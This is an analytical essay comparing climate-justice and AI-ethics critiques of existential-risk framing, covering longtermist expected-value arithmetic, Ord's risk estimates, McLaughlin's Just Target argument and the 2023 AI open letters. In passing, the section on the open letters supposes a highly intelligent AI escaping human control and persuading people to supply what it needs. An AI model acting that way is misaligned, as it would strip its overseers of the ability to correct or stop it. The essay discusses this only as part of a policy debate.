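# The climate justice and AI ethics critiques of existential-risk framing compared

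## What the two critiques say

Existential-risk framing means judging how much a danger matters mainly by whether it could end humanity or ruin its long-run prospects. Writers on climate justice argue that this framing discounts the harm warming already does to people who did little to cause it. Researchers in AI ethics argue that talk of human extinction leads researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety to neglect the harm algorithms do to people now. The two objections sound similar but rest on partly different premises, so evidence against one may not refute the other.

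### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The term goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin, 2024) and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) use it to mean extinction only. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count under Bostrom's definition but doesn't under the narrower one.

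Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the main one. Longtermism's best-known defenders, including the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. People can fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone now alive, but critics often treat the two views as a package.

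Climate justice is a field of study and a movement concerned with who causes climate change, who suffers from it and who owes what to whom. *Critical climate justice* (Sultana, 2021) stresses unequal exposure and vulnerability, and the obligations that follow. Advocates have in mind cases like the 2022 floods in Pakistan, which killed more than 1,700 people in a country that produces about 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases.

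AI ethics researchers and advocates are mainly concerned with harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. The AI safety community is mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of control over it. The two communities also use different vocabulary. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that injustice and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers in a model) were concerns of the safety papers.

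Wrongful arrest is a typical subject for AI ethics. In 2024 a face recognition match led police to arrest and jail Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud. He showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check, and prosecutors dropped the charges. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let his suit against the detective go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

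### The climate justice critique

The philosopher Émile Torres made an unusually full statement of the climate objection in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in Current Affairs (2021). As a chain of premises it looks like this:

1. Existential-risk framing gives a danger priority according to its chance of ending humanity or its long-run prospects.
2. Warming that stops short of a runaway greenhouse effect will probably do neither, so it ranks low.
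3. The same warming will kill, impoverish and displace very large numbers of people, and has begun to.
4. Most of them live in poor countries, while the very rich, who did most to cause the damage, will suffer least.
5. People who adopt the framing spend limited money and attention on other things.
6. Many of those people are themselves rich, and the framing relieves them of an obligation.

Therefore existential-risk framing is a bad guide to climate priorities, and acting on it wrongs the people whom climate change hurts most.

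The first two premises rest on arithmetic. Torres quotes a 2021 paper in which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves suppose that a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a million lives in expectation (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). On the same figures, preventing every death in the Pakistani floods would be worth about as much as cutting extinction risk by 1.7 in 100 billion. Anyone who sets priorities by this calculation alone will struggle to rank a flood, or even a century of floods, near the top. This problem applies most to strong longtermists. People who treat the far future as one priority among several need not rely on this calculation alone, and some philosophers deny that tiny chances of benefiting enormous numbers of people add up in this way.

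Premise 4 is hardly in dispute. As McLaughlin points out, MacAskill agrees that warming will do the most harm to the vulnerable people who contributed least to it. The disagreement is over how much that should count.

Premise 5 has weaker support. Torres cites Bostrom's warning against frittering resources away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", but advice to move money doesn't show that anyone moved it. A 2022 essay on the environmental website Resilience makes the bluntest form of the charge, that longtermism "fatally distracts us" from climate chaos. Finding out whether it distracts anybody would require studying how people behave.

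### The AI ethics critique

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, give a careful version of the second objection, written for medical ethicists. With the sharper points that other critics add, the premises are these:

1. AI systems already do serious harm through bias, false information and loss of privacy.
2. Much of it falls on people who are already at a disadvantage.
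3. An AI system that escapes human control and destroys humanity is a speculative danger, and nobody can work out its probability from past cases.
4. Existential-risk framing puts that danger first all the same.
5. Attention, research money and legislators' time are limited, so present harms get less of them.
6. The people who promote the framing come from a narrow group, and some run companies that gain from it.

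Therefore AI policy should give present harms a much larger place than existential-risk framing allows.

To support premise 2, Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. Premise 3 has no counterpart on the climate side, where critics complain that a well-understood danger gets too little weight. Premise 3 also depends on the state of the technology, so it can become stronger or weaker from year to year, unlike an argument about who suffers from floods.

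Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed a narrower argument, which they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they lobby for self-regulation, it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and it shifts legislation towards AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present harm. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

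Risto Uuk and his co-authors found little support for the claim. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and noted that California's governor had signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their evidence consists mostly of examples from 2023 and 2024, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Even if they are entirely right, they have answered only premise 5 and part of premise 6, so an AI ethics researcher could accept their findings and still hold that the ranking is wrong.

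### Four claims

Both critiques bundle together four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The priority claim, which is mainly moral, is that existential-risk framing ranks present harms too low. Hupfer argues in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* that longtermists must either accept that their view may lead to "systemic neglect of present people" or look for a principle that sometimes puts present people first without giving up the theory. Hupfer considers several such principles and rejects them. Barrett and Schmidt, however, think in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the conflicts between longtermism and values such as justice and equality become less obvious on closer inspection.

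The displacement claim is that concern with extinction takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it can be false while the priority claim is true. Suppose alarm about extinction made legislators curious about AI of every kind, and funding for work on face recognition doubled as a result. Nothing would have been displaced, but a ranking that puts Osorio's jailing at the bottom could still be mistaken. Displacement can also happen without anyone doing wrong, if existential risk does deserve the money that is moved to it. A critic who proves displacement must therefore still make the moral argument that the work that lost out deserved better.

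The distribution claim is that the neglected harms fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged. If the neglect were spread evenly, this claim would fail, but the first two might still hold. The distribution claim gives the priority claim much of its moral force, at least for anyone who thinks help should go first to the worst off. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces part of the quarrel to this difference in values, with egalitarian values more common in AI ethics and utilitarian ones in AI safety. The climate version adds that high emitters owe the flood's victims a debt because they helped cause the flood. No single emitter caused it, though, whereas Osorio can sue a particular detective.

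The authority claim is that the people who set the priorities are unrepresentative or gain from them. The Wilson Center's *Without Centering Race, Identity, and Indigeneity, Climate Responses Miss the Mark* describes the climate problems of poor countries as underrepresented in both research and global governance. The charge is more pointed for AI because some of the people who warn about the technology also sell it. Bristow and colleagues observe that describing AI as world-ending makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries with something to hide, such as tobacco, have usually played down their dangers, and that many academics with nothing to sell share the worry.

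The authority claim cannot refute a ranking of dangers, because a biased speaker can still be right, but it can lower outsiders' trust in the ranking. It may also matter for its own sake, if people have a right to a say in which dangers their governments tackle first.

### Where each side starts

Existential-risk framing usually lowers the priority of climate change and raises that of AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI. In a 2014 remark that Current Affairs reprinted, the investor Peter Thiel said people were thinking far too much about climate change and far too little about AI.

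Existential-risk framing therefore lowers the priority of climate change as a whole. It raises the priority of AI, but because of harms other than the ones that concern AI ethics researchers. This still gives those researchers an opportunity, because a legislator who fears superhuman AI has at least started to think about regulating AI companies, and someone can then raise face recognition. Climate justice advocates have no similar opportunity, since deciding that warming is survivable makes nobody more willing to pay for flood defences.

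The AI camps also compete more directly, to shape the same laws and even to define the same words. Bristow and colleagues note that if "safety" means only protection from extinction, a biased policing tool is not a safety problem, even when someone goes to jail because of it.

### Divisions among the critics

Critics in both groups disagree among themselves. Many climate activists use the language of extinction, and one of the best-known movements is called Extinction Rebellion. Rupert Read, a philosopher who attacks longtermism in The Conversation, keeps the existential frame and disputes premise 2, leaving open the possibility that ecological collapse could threaten the species. Academic philosophers of climate justice mostly avoid such language. McLaughlin suggests this is because their theories begin by asking what limit on warming would be fair and tolerable, and extinction would not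 come up if states kept to that limit.

Others object to measuring danger at the level of the species. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through the destruction of their societies, so they find it strange to start with a catastrophe that counts only when it reaches everyone. Bill Gates wrote before the UN climate conference in Belém that climate change is not an existential risk to humanity. Kolinjivadi responds in *Existential risk for whom?* that inequality exposes billions of people to immediate harm. AI ethics researchers also disagree about the word "existential", and some use it for threats to a person or a community.

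AI ethics researchers disagree about whether to engage with AI safety at all. Jecker and colleagues want policymakers to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, while harsher critics regard the topic as company publicity. Few researchers openly attack the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort papers from both fields by how they treat the other, and checked the unusual cases by hand. About 95 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 set out to discredit it, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

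Many people work on both kinds of problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and classed 51 percent of authors with two or more papers as mixed. The label is generous, since it depends on matching keywords, and a person can write about both subjects while caring mostly about one. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea of two hostile camps.

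### How the cases test the claims

Eight cases are relevant to the four claims. The dispute over how longtermists rank climate change is relevant to the priority claim because the two sides disagree about probabilities as well as values. The 2023 open letters on AI risk and the extinction warnings of September 2026 are relevant to the authority claim because of who issued them, and to the displacement claim because of what the press and lawmakers did afterward.

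Experiments can also test for displacement by measuring whether worry about one danger crowds out worry about another. An older version of this fear in climate policy is that adaptation (protection from the effects of warming) would weaken the will to cut emissions. The case of small island states draws attention to how harm is distributed, and makes it harder to say whose existence an existential risk concerns. Air pollution and data centres are each a single source of both present and future harm, so acting on one kind of harm need not mean neglecting the other. The research projects, laws and alliances that join the two AI camps test the displacement claim in practice, since they show whether the same money and the same statute can serve both camps.

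## Longtermist rankings of climate change and the climate justice reply

Climate justice writers object to a ranking that puts climate change below AI and comes largely from two books, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord and MacAskill accept that warming could do enormous harm, so critics can't refute them just by describing that harm.

### How climate change comes to rank below AI

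Ord's table gives his best guess at the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He puts climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and "unaligned" AI, meaning roughly systems whose aims conflict with humanity's, at 1 in 10. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point when it becomes unavoidable, so warming that made extinction unavoidable this century would count even if the last deaths came much later.

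On episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked Ord how he reached these figures. For AI, he multiplied two guesses, a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future, to get 10 percent. He had no similar calculation for climate change. He had looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming, in which substantial areas remained habitable, and he knew of no mechanism by which warming would plausibly end civilisation for good. His 1 in 1,000 estimate mainly allows for the models being wrong. Ord pointed out that scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first atomic bomb, and that such a large change to the climate might also have effects nobody has thought of.

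Ord calls his estimates subjective and means them as orders of magnitude. He puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from climate change, so even if his climate figure were ten times too low, AI would still be ten times as risky. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years after the book came out, he judged the existential risk from climate change to be lower still, because emissions are running below the worst-case path and scientists have become more confident that the climate is not extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. He said at the start that he would leave aside "ongoing harms". That is reasonable in a talk about existential risk, but it is a problem when people use the resulting list to decide what matters overall.

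In a passage reprinted in Schliesser (2022), *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees. He writes that this would do enormous harm to poor farming countries in the tropics and that, since they contributed least to the problem, it would be "a colossal injustice". But he finds it hard to see even this leading directly to the collapse of civilisation, because richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would come through "relatively unscathed". The uneven distribution of the harm makes it unjust, and is also his reason for thinking that civilisation would survive. The same amount of damage would presumably rank higher if it fell on rich and poor alike.

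Ord's concession is more general. He said on the podcast that climate change could cause "a very large amount of human misery and damage", which doesn't specify who would bear the harm. The plainest acknowledgement of unequal harm is in Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023), a report on the website of MacAskill's book. Halstead expects the costs to fall disproportionately on low- and middle-income countries, and thinks a significant fraction of those countries may end up poorer than they are today. He writes of "a clear moral responsibility not to impose this harm". He also struggled to get his estimate of the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000, and his best guess at the indirect risk, through great-power war, was about the same.

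Other researchers dispute the science behind these judgements. McLaughlin notes that there has been little research on very high temperatures, and that warming might do its worst damage indirectly, by spreading disease or making war more likely. *Existential Change* objects that some writers ask whether the Earth would become uninhabitable because that question is easier to answer than whether climate change is an existential risk. Proponents of the justice objection can accept all of Ord's probabilities and still hold that the ranking is wrong.

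### A worked example

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two measures. Measure A, a programme of flood defences and heat shelters in poor countries, will certainly save 100,000 lives this decade. Measure B will cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, B saves an expected 8,000 lives (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶), so A is better. If we count 100 trillion future people, B saves an expected 100 million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶), a thousand times as many as A.

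B would also win with far fewer future people, since the two measures break even at 100 billion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill mentioned a low estimate of about 1,000 future people for every person alive today, or 8 trillion.

Many people think that a benefit should count for more when it goes to somebody poor. Suppose the government agrees and counts each life that A saves three times:

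| People counted for B | Value of B in lives | A counted once (100,000) | A counted three times (300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living | 8,000 | A ahead, 12.5 to 1 | A ahead, 37.5 to 1 |
| 8 trillion future | 8 million | B ahead, 80 to 1 | B ahead, about 27 to 1 |
| 100 trillion future | 100 million | B ahead, 1,000 to 1 | B ahead, about 333 to 1 |

The extra weight barely matters. For A to rank first again in the last row, the government would have to count each of A's beneficiaries more than a thousand times, and hardly anyone who favours the poor has so large a weight in mind.

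One could instead dispute the inputs. Nobody can measure a reduction of one in a million, and if B really cuts the risk by one in a billion, A and B tie even with 100 trillion people to come. One could also question the number of future people. If humanity went on facing Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 in every century, it could expect to last only about six more centuries. At 10 billion births per century, that makes 60 billion future people, so a reduction of one in a million is worth 60,000 lives, and A wins. Ord says that humanity could not survive many centuries at this level of risk, so a future of trillions presupposes that the dangerous period ends. These objections are serious, but they have nothing to do with justice, since someone who didn't care about poverty could make them and better evidence could remove them.

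Anyone who thinks that choosing B would wrong the poor must therefore dispute the adding-up itself. An essay in The Philosopher traces longtermism to two propositions, that future people count and that numbers matter. Climate justice writers care about people who will live with the warming of 2100, so they can hardly reject the first proposition and have to reject or limit the second.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives one reason for doing so in an extract published by Porchlight as *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*. He separates the point that money does more good for a poor person from the point that wealthy countries have imposed risks on poorer ones by emitting greenhouse gases. A multiplier can represent only the first point. Someone who floods a neighbour's house still owes the neighbour the repair money, even if a charity could do more good with it.

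### The objections to adding up

Torres, writing in Current Affairs, turns Greaves and MacAskill's calculation into a choice between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that 100 trillion future people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin to choose between them, which Torres expects readers to find appalling. The example appeals to intuition, and it works best against someone whose only moral commitment is to the calculation.

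Torres also quotes Greaves and MacAskill's advice that, when evaluating actions, one can often initially ignore the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years and treat them as "little more than tie-breakers". That period would cover all the harm Torres has in mind, including to the 18 million people in Bangladesh who may have to leave their homes by 2050. Bostrom's remark that the worst catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" supports Torres's case less well. Bostrom was writing about past wars, plagues and earthquakes, and in the passage on warming that Torres quotes, he says that warming would be "a huge harm" in absolute terms.

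A more damaging passage comes from the longtermist Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. He suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so the effects spread further. Beckstead said the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but the passage shows that adding up long-run effects can lead to giving less weight to saving lives in poor countries. It doesn't show that longtermists generally reason this way about where to spend money.

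The philosopher Alice Crary attacks the method in Radical Philosophy's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She argues that longtermists assume one can measure wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe" and compare totals across space and time. But recognising an injustice requires knowing its history and which institutions sustain it, and a total leaves these out. Two worlds might have the same number of heat deaths, even if the victims in one were merely unlucky while those in the other descended from people whose land was taken by the ancestors of those who burned the coal. Crary concludes that ranking dangers by their risk of extinction makes present climate deaths count for less. Since most of those deaths are among racialised and Indigenous groups, whose vulnerability comes from earlier injustice, she sees "a racist strain" in longtermist thinking.

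If Crary is right, no choice of weights would repair the calculation in the table. But her position creates a problem for climate justice advocates, who also use numbers and care whether a flood kills 1,700 people or 17. They need a rule that allows adding up in some cases but forbids it when tiny chances for possible people outweigh the deaths of actual ones. Hupfer examined several principles meant to protect present people and rejected them, and Crary doesn't offer one. She would rather "dissolve" the puzzles than solve them, which may be the right attitude for a philosopher but is of limited help to a finance minister choosing between two proposals.

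Crary also objects in a way that accepts the longtermists' aims. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly. She asks why that should make it less urgent. Halstead answers that other causes of war matter much more, so someone worried about war between India and Pakistan would do better to work on relations between the two countries. His estimate is a guess, and he admits that there is almost no literature on the subject.

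McLaughlin also cites the philosopher Kyle Whyte for the complaint that a threshold set at the level of the species excludes catastrophes many Indigenous peoples have already lived through. He cites another philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, among those who regard climate damage to Indigenous ways of life as a continuation of colonial violence. On that view, a drowned village belongs to a series of wrongs with known perpetrators, and it is a mistake to treat it as a small instance of a global hazard. Neither claim was necessarily aimed at longtermists, but both bear on adding up gains and losses across humanity, because they concern losses to particular peoples that gains to humanity in general do not make up for.

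### How longtermists answer

MacAskill replies that the conflict is smaller than it looks. He told Publishers Weekly (*Future People Count*, 2022) that there is "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and what is best for future generations, citing the fight against extreme climate change as an example. In *The Case for Longtermism* (2022) he calls the move away from carbon a "win-win". Halstead goes further and describes climate change as a proof of concept for longtermism. Carbon dioxide concentrations take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels, and he expects the sea to rise by 10 metres over 10,000 years. Economists who refuse to discount future people's welfare merely because it lies in the future also tend to favour stronger climate policy.

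This reply is convincing for cutting emissions, but much less so for adaptation and compensation. A heat shelter in Karachi protects people for a few decades but does little for anyone in the year 5000, and the same is true of compensating a family whose house has washed away. The overlap between present and long-term benefits is therefore smallest for the kinds of help that people already suffering from warming need most.

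Longtermists also insist that present harm still counts. Torres (2022), in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, complained that their writing leaves readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". This is half right about Halstead's report. He expects average income to rise by several hundred percent by 2100 despite warming, but he also predicts flooding, drought and heat stress for the people least able to cope. He also helped set up a fund that has directed millions of dollars to climate charities.

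Halstead's talk of responsibility raises a difficulty that he doesn't pursue. If rich emitters have a duty not to impose this harm, then part of the case for climate action doesn't depend on how much good it does and can't be counted in a sum of lives. He could reply that he is advising donors about money they are free to give away, while the duty falls on those who emit. That would reconcile the two positions only for donors who owe nothing, and people who have grown rich in a high-emitting economy may owe some of the money they think is theirs to give.

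The main reply is about what an extra dollar achieves given how everyone else is spending theirs. Halstead puts yearly climate spending at about $10 billion by philanthropists and $1 trillion by society as a whole, and says that other global catastrophic risks receive a tiny fraction of this. He would like those risks to get comparable attention, without climate change getting less. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded to advise people on careers, makes the same case in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It puts AI first and estimates that only about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling it. It says that the world's poorest people will suffer most from climate change, but considers the problem far less neglected.

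This is sensible advice for a single donor, and it answers the charge that longtermists think climate change unimportant. But a trillion dollars of climate spending includes many solar farms and electric cars, and could include almost nothing for flood defences in the poorest countries. A donor who cares about justice would want to know how neglected a particular measure is, such as flood defences, and total climate spending doesn't show this. Estimates of neglect also go out of date as people and money move into AI safety.

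Halstead adds that his ranking holds even if only living people matter. It does not hold in the worked example, where B would have to cut extinction risk by 1 in 80,000 to match A. But it could hold for a danger that is both large and near, as many people believe AI to be.

Marginal reasoning is also not enough for governments, which have to decide how to divide society's resources as a whole. Halstead says he is not giving advice on that question. When the UN Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda* proposed to "enhance long-termism", Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach objected in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), asking who would have to make sacrifices for future generations and who would get to decide.

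### McLaughlin and the Just Target

McLaughlin set out to explain why philosophers of climate justice avoid the activists' talk of extinction. He rejects the explanation that these philosophers agree with Ord and MacAskill that warming won't kill everyone, partly because they avoided such talk long before the two books appeared. The two literatures also differ in attitude. MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress on climate change", while the philosopher Henry Shue calls the political response "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". Ord warns against trying to apportion blame, whereas culpability for past emissions is one of the main subjects of the climate justice literature.

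McLaughlin's own explanation turns on how theories of climate justice are built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* lists the typical questions, among them who has which responsibilities and how to share out a limited greenhouse gas budget. To answer them, a philosopher first needs a limit on warming. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Climate change has impact costs, such as drowned land and failed harvests. A theory of climate justice must say how high these may go before they become morally unacceptable. The philosopher Simon Caney calls this limit the Just Target.
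2. Keeping to the limit creates further costs, for cutting emissions and for protecting people from the warming that still occurs. The main duties of climate justice are duties to bear a fair share of these costs, which some philosophers divide by past emissions and others by present wealth.
3. Every plausible limit lies well below catastrophe. Caney discusses a demanding version, on which warming must not worsen inequality, and a minimal one, on which everyone must still be able to get basics such as food, education and healthcare. Darrel Moellendorf's version forbids warming that sets back the fight against poverty.
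4. Extinction therefore never grounds the main duties.
5. States have failed to keep to any of these limits. Moellendorf's limit, which many regard as the least demanding, rules out more than 1.5°C of warming, and he thinks the world will probably miss even that without large-scale geoengineering.
6. Once states flout their duties, philosophers need a "nonideal" theory, one that says what people may or should do when others don't comply. Extinction risk may matter there.

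The first four steps imply that rich countries owe poor ones the same emission cuts and flood defences whether the existential risk from climate change is 1 in 1,000, as Ord estimates, or 1 in 10. Activists who try to prove that warming could end humanity are therefore defending a premise that the justice case doesn't need. If longtermists show that warming probably won't end humanity, they explain why climate change ranks low on a list drawn up for another purpose, but they don't weaken the justice case.

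McLaughlin considers three ways extinction might return at step 6. The first is that endangering the species is a separate wrong. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity has value in itself, as a bearer of language, reason and art, and that each generation has some reason to keep it going. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much, because any route to extinction through warming would involve so much suffering that the duty to prevent the suffering would already be stronger. Frick's view also treats humanity as undivided, which fits badly with a field that studies how some groups have dominated others.

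The second possibility comes from Samuel Scheffler, who imagines that everyone has become infertile and that humanity will die out with the people now alive. He thinks that many of our activities would then lose their point. If so, anyone who puts the human future in doubt harms people living today by making it harder for them to find their lives worthwhile. McLaughlin finds this more promising, but observes that young people who believe humanity is doomed are often angry and anxious without giving up on life. They are also afraid for themselves and their families, so their distress is poor evidence of how the prospect of extinction itself affects people.

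McLaughlin thinks the third possibility, protest, is the most plausible, since what people may do to resist a threat seems to depend partly on how bad the threat is. John Rawls thought that protesters in a nearly just society must stay peaceful, act in public and accept punishment, but McLaughlin doubts that any large emitter is nearly just. Serious injustice short of catastrophe could therefore justify some covert or destructive protest. The risk of extinction would have the limited role of helping to determine how far protesters may go, for instance whether they may sabotage a pipeline as well as block a road.

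The writer Andreas Malm argues that when activists consider sabotaging fossil fuel equipment, they must balance property rights against a weight that tends "towards the infinite because it encompasses all values". This is very close to the reasoning in the worked example, where a large enough stake outweighs everything else. Critics who reject such a calculation when its result outweighs flood defences also have reason to distrust it when Malm uses it to justify breaking the law. His proposals, which include letting down the tyres of SUVs after warning the owners, are much milder than his premise would permit. McLaughlin sees the danger and compares the argument with those for geoengineering, whose advocates also appeal to an emergency to avoid the usual demand for justification. He leaves open how far protesters may go, and whether a militant minority would help or damage the mass movement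 that many climate justice writers are counting on.

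## The 2023 open letters on AI risk and the AI ethics reply

AI ethics researchers had criticized talk of extinction for years, but their criticism became widely known only in 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. The critics who replied to the first letter agreed with more of it than their tone suggests.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, so that advanced systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for AI regulators, tracking of large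 pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

As evidence that AI could be dangerous, the institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The four did not welcome the citation. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals and had themselves suggested watermarking, but according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the proposals. In *Statement from the listed authors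 of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), they wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploited labour.

Their point about people and corporations is partly about blame. If a hiring program discriminates, a regulator can fine both the company that chose to sell it and the company that chose to use it. It is much harder to say whom to fine for "powerful digital minds", the letter's phrase for future systems. But the signatories were also concerned about corporate power. They wrote that decisions about AI development "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control.

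The letter does not mention biased decisions, surveillance or the treatment of workers who label data. The proposed pause would have applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, so even if every lab had complied, the police could have gone on using the same face recognition software. Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

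The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But the letter is a poor example of companies using talk of doom to advertise their products, because a pause would have cost the leading labs money. A competitor who had fallen behind would have had more to gain from a pause.

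### The one-sentence statement and climate change

The second letter fits the authority claim better, because the heads of the leading labs signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The list on the *Statement on AI Risk* includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Bill Gates and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped compare the ethics and safety literatures.

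The sentence does not mention climate change. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. They did not explain the omission when stating these aims or in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The words "such as" introduce pandemics and nuclear war as examples, so the signatories were not denying that climate change belongs on the list.

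Existential-risk framing alone doesn't explain why the statement named nuclear war but not climate change. Ord rates the two as equally likely to cause an existential catastrophe, so a list based only on that risk would include both or neither. Nuclear weapons may have been the more useful comparison. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, likened the moment to the period before the first atomic bomb and said the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Some supporters guessed online that naming climate change would have drawn attacks from both American parties, while others thought leaving it out made the statement look right-wing.

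Not everyone who works on climate change objected. The campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute joined the Elders, a group of former political leaders, in a letter that named the climate crisis along with pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. We can therefore infer little from the omission about what AI safety advocates as a whole think of climate change.

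Many members of the public made the comparison anyway. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, had found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement. When it asked a new sample for their reasons in a follow-up survey, about 31 percent disagreed, and 36 percent of those said that other problems mattered more. Climate change came up particularly often, and one person called it "a closer problem". Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43 percent against 28 percent). These people objected to a ranking, and Rethink Priorities points out that they might still support action on AI.

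*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, made a similar objection at length. It put climate change back on the list and argued that extinction by AI did not belong there. The researchers thought such an extinction very unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Until machines could run the whole economy, people would have many chances to notice the danger and step in. The researchers also argued that legislators can pass only so many laws, and that society already spends little on deflecting asteroids because other dangers are more likely.

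Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances to intervene would be worth much, since a machine far more intelligent than people might persuade them to give it whatever it needed. They see the pause letter as an attempt to use an earlier chance. Richards and colleagues are more convincing when they describe a conflict between policies. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep dangerous systems out of reach, but could also make it harder to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. Legislators would have to choose between these goals even if they had enough attention for all of them.

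They accept that some research on extinction risk should continue. One of them is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also argued for concentrating on current problems. People from large AI companies took both sides, so company interests can't explain the whole disagreement.

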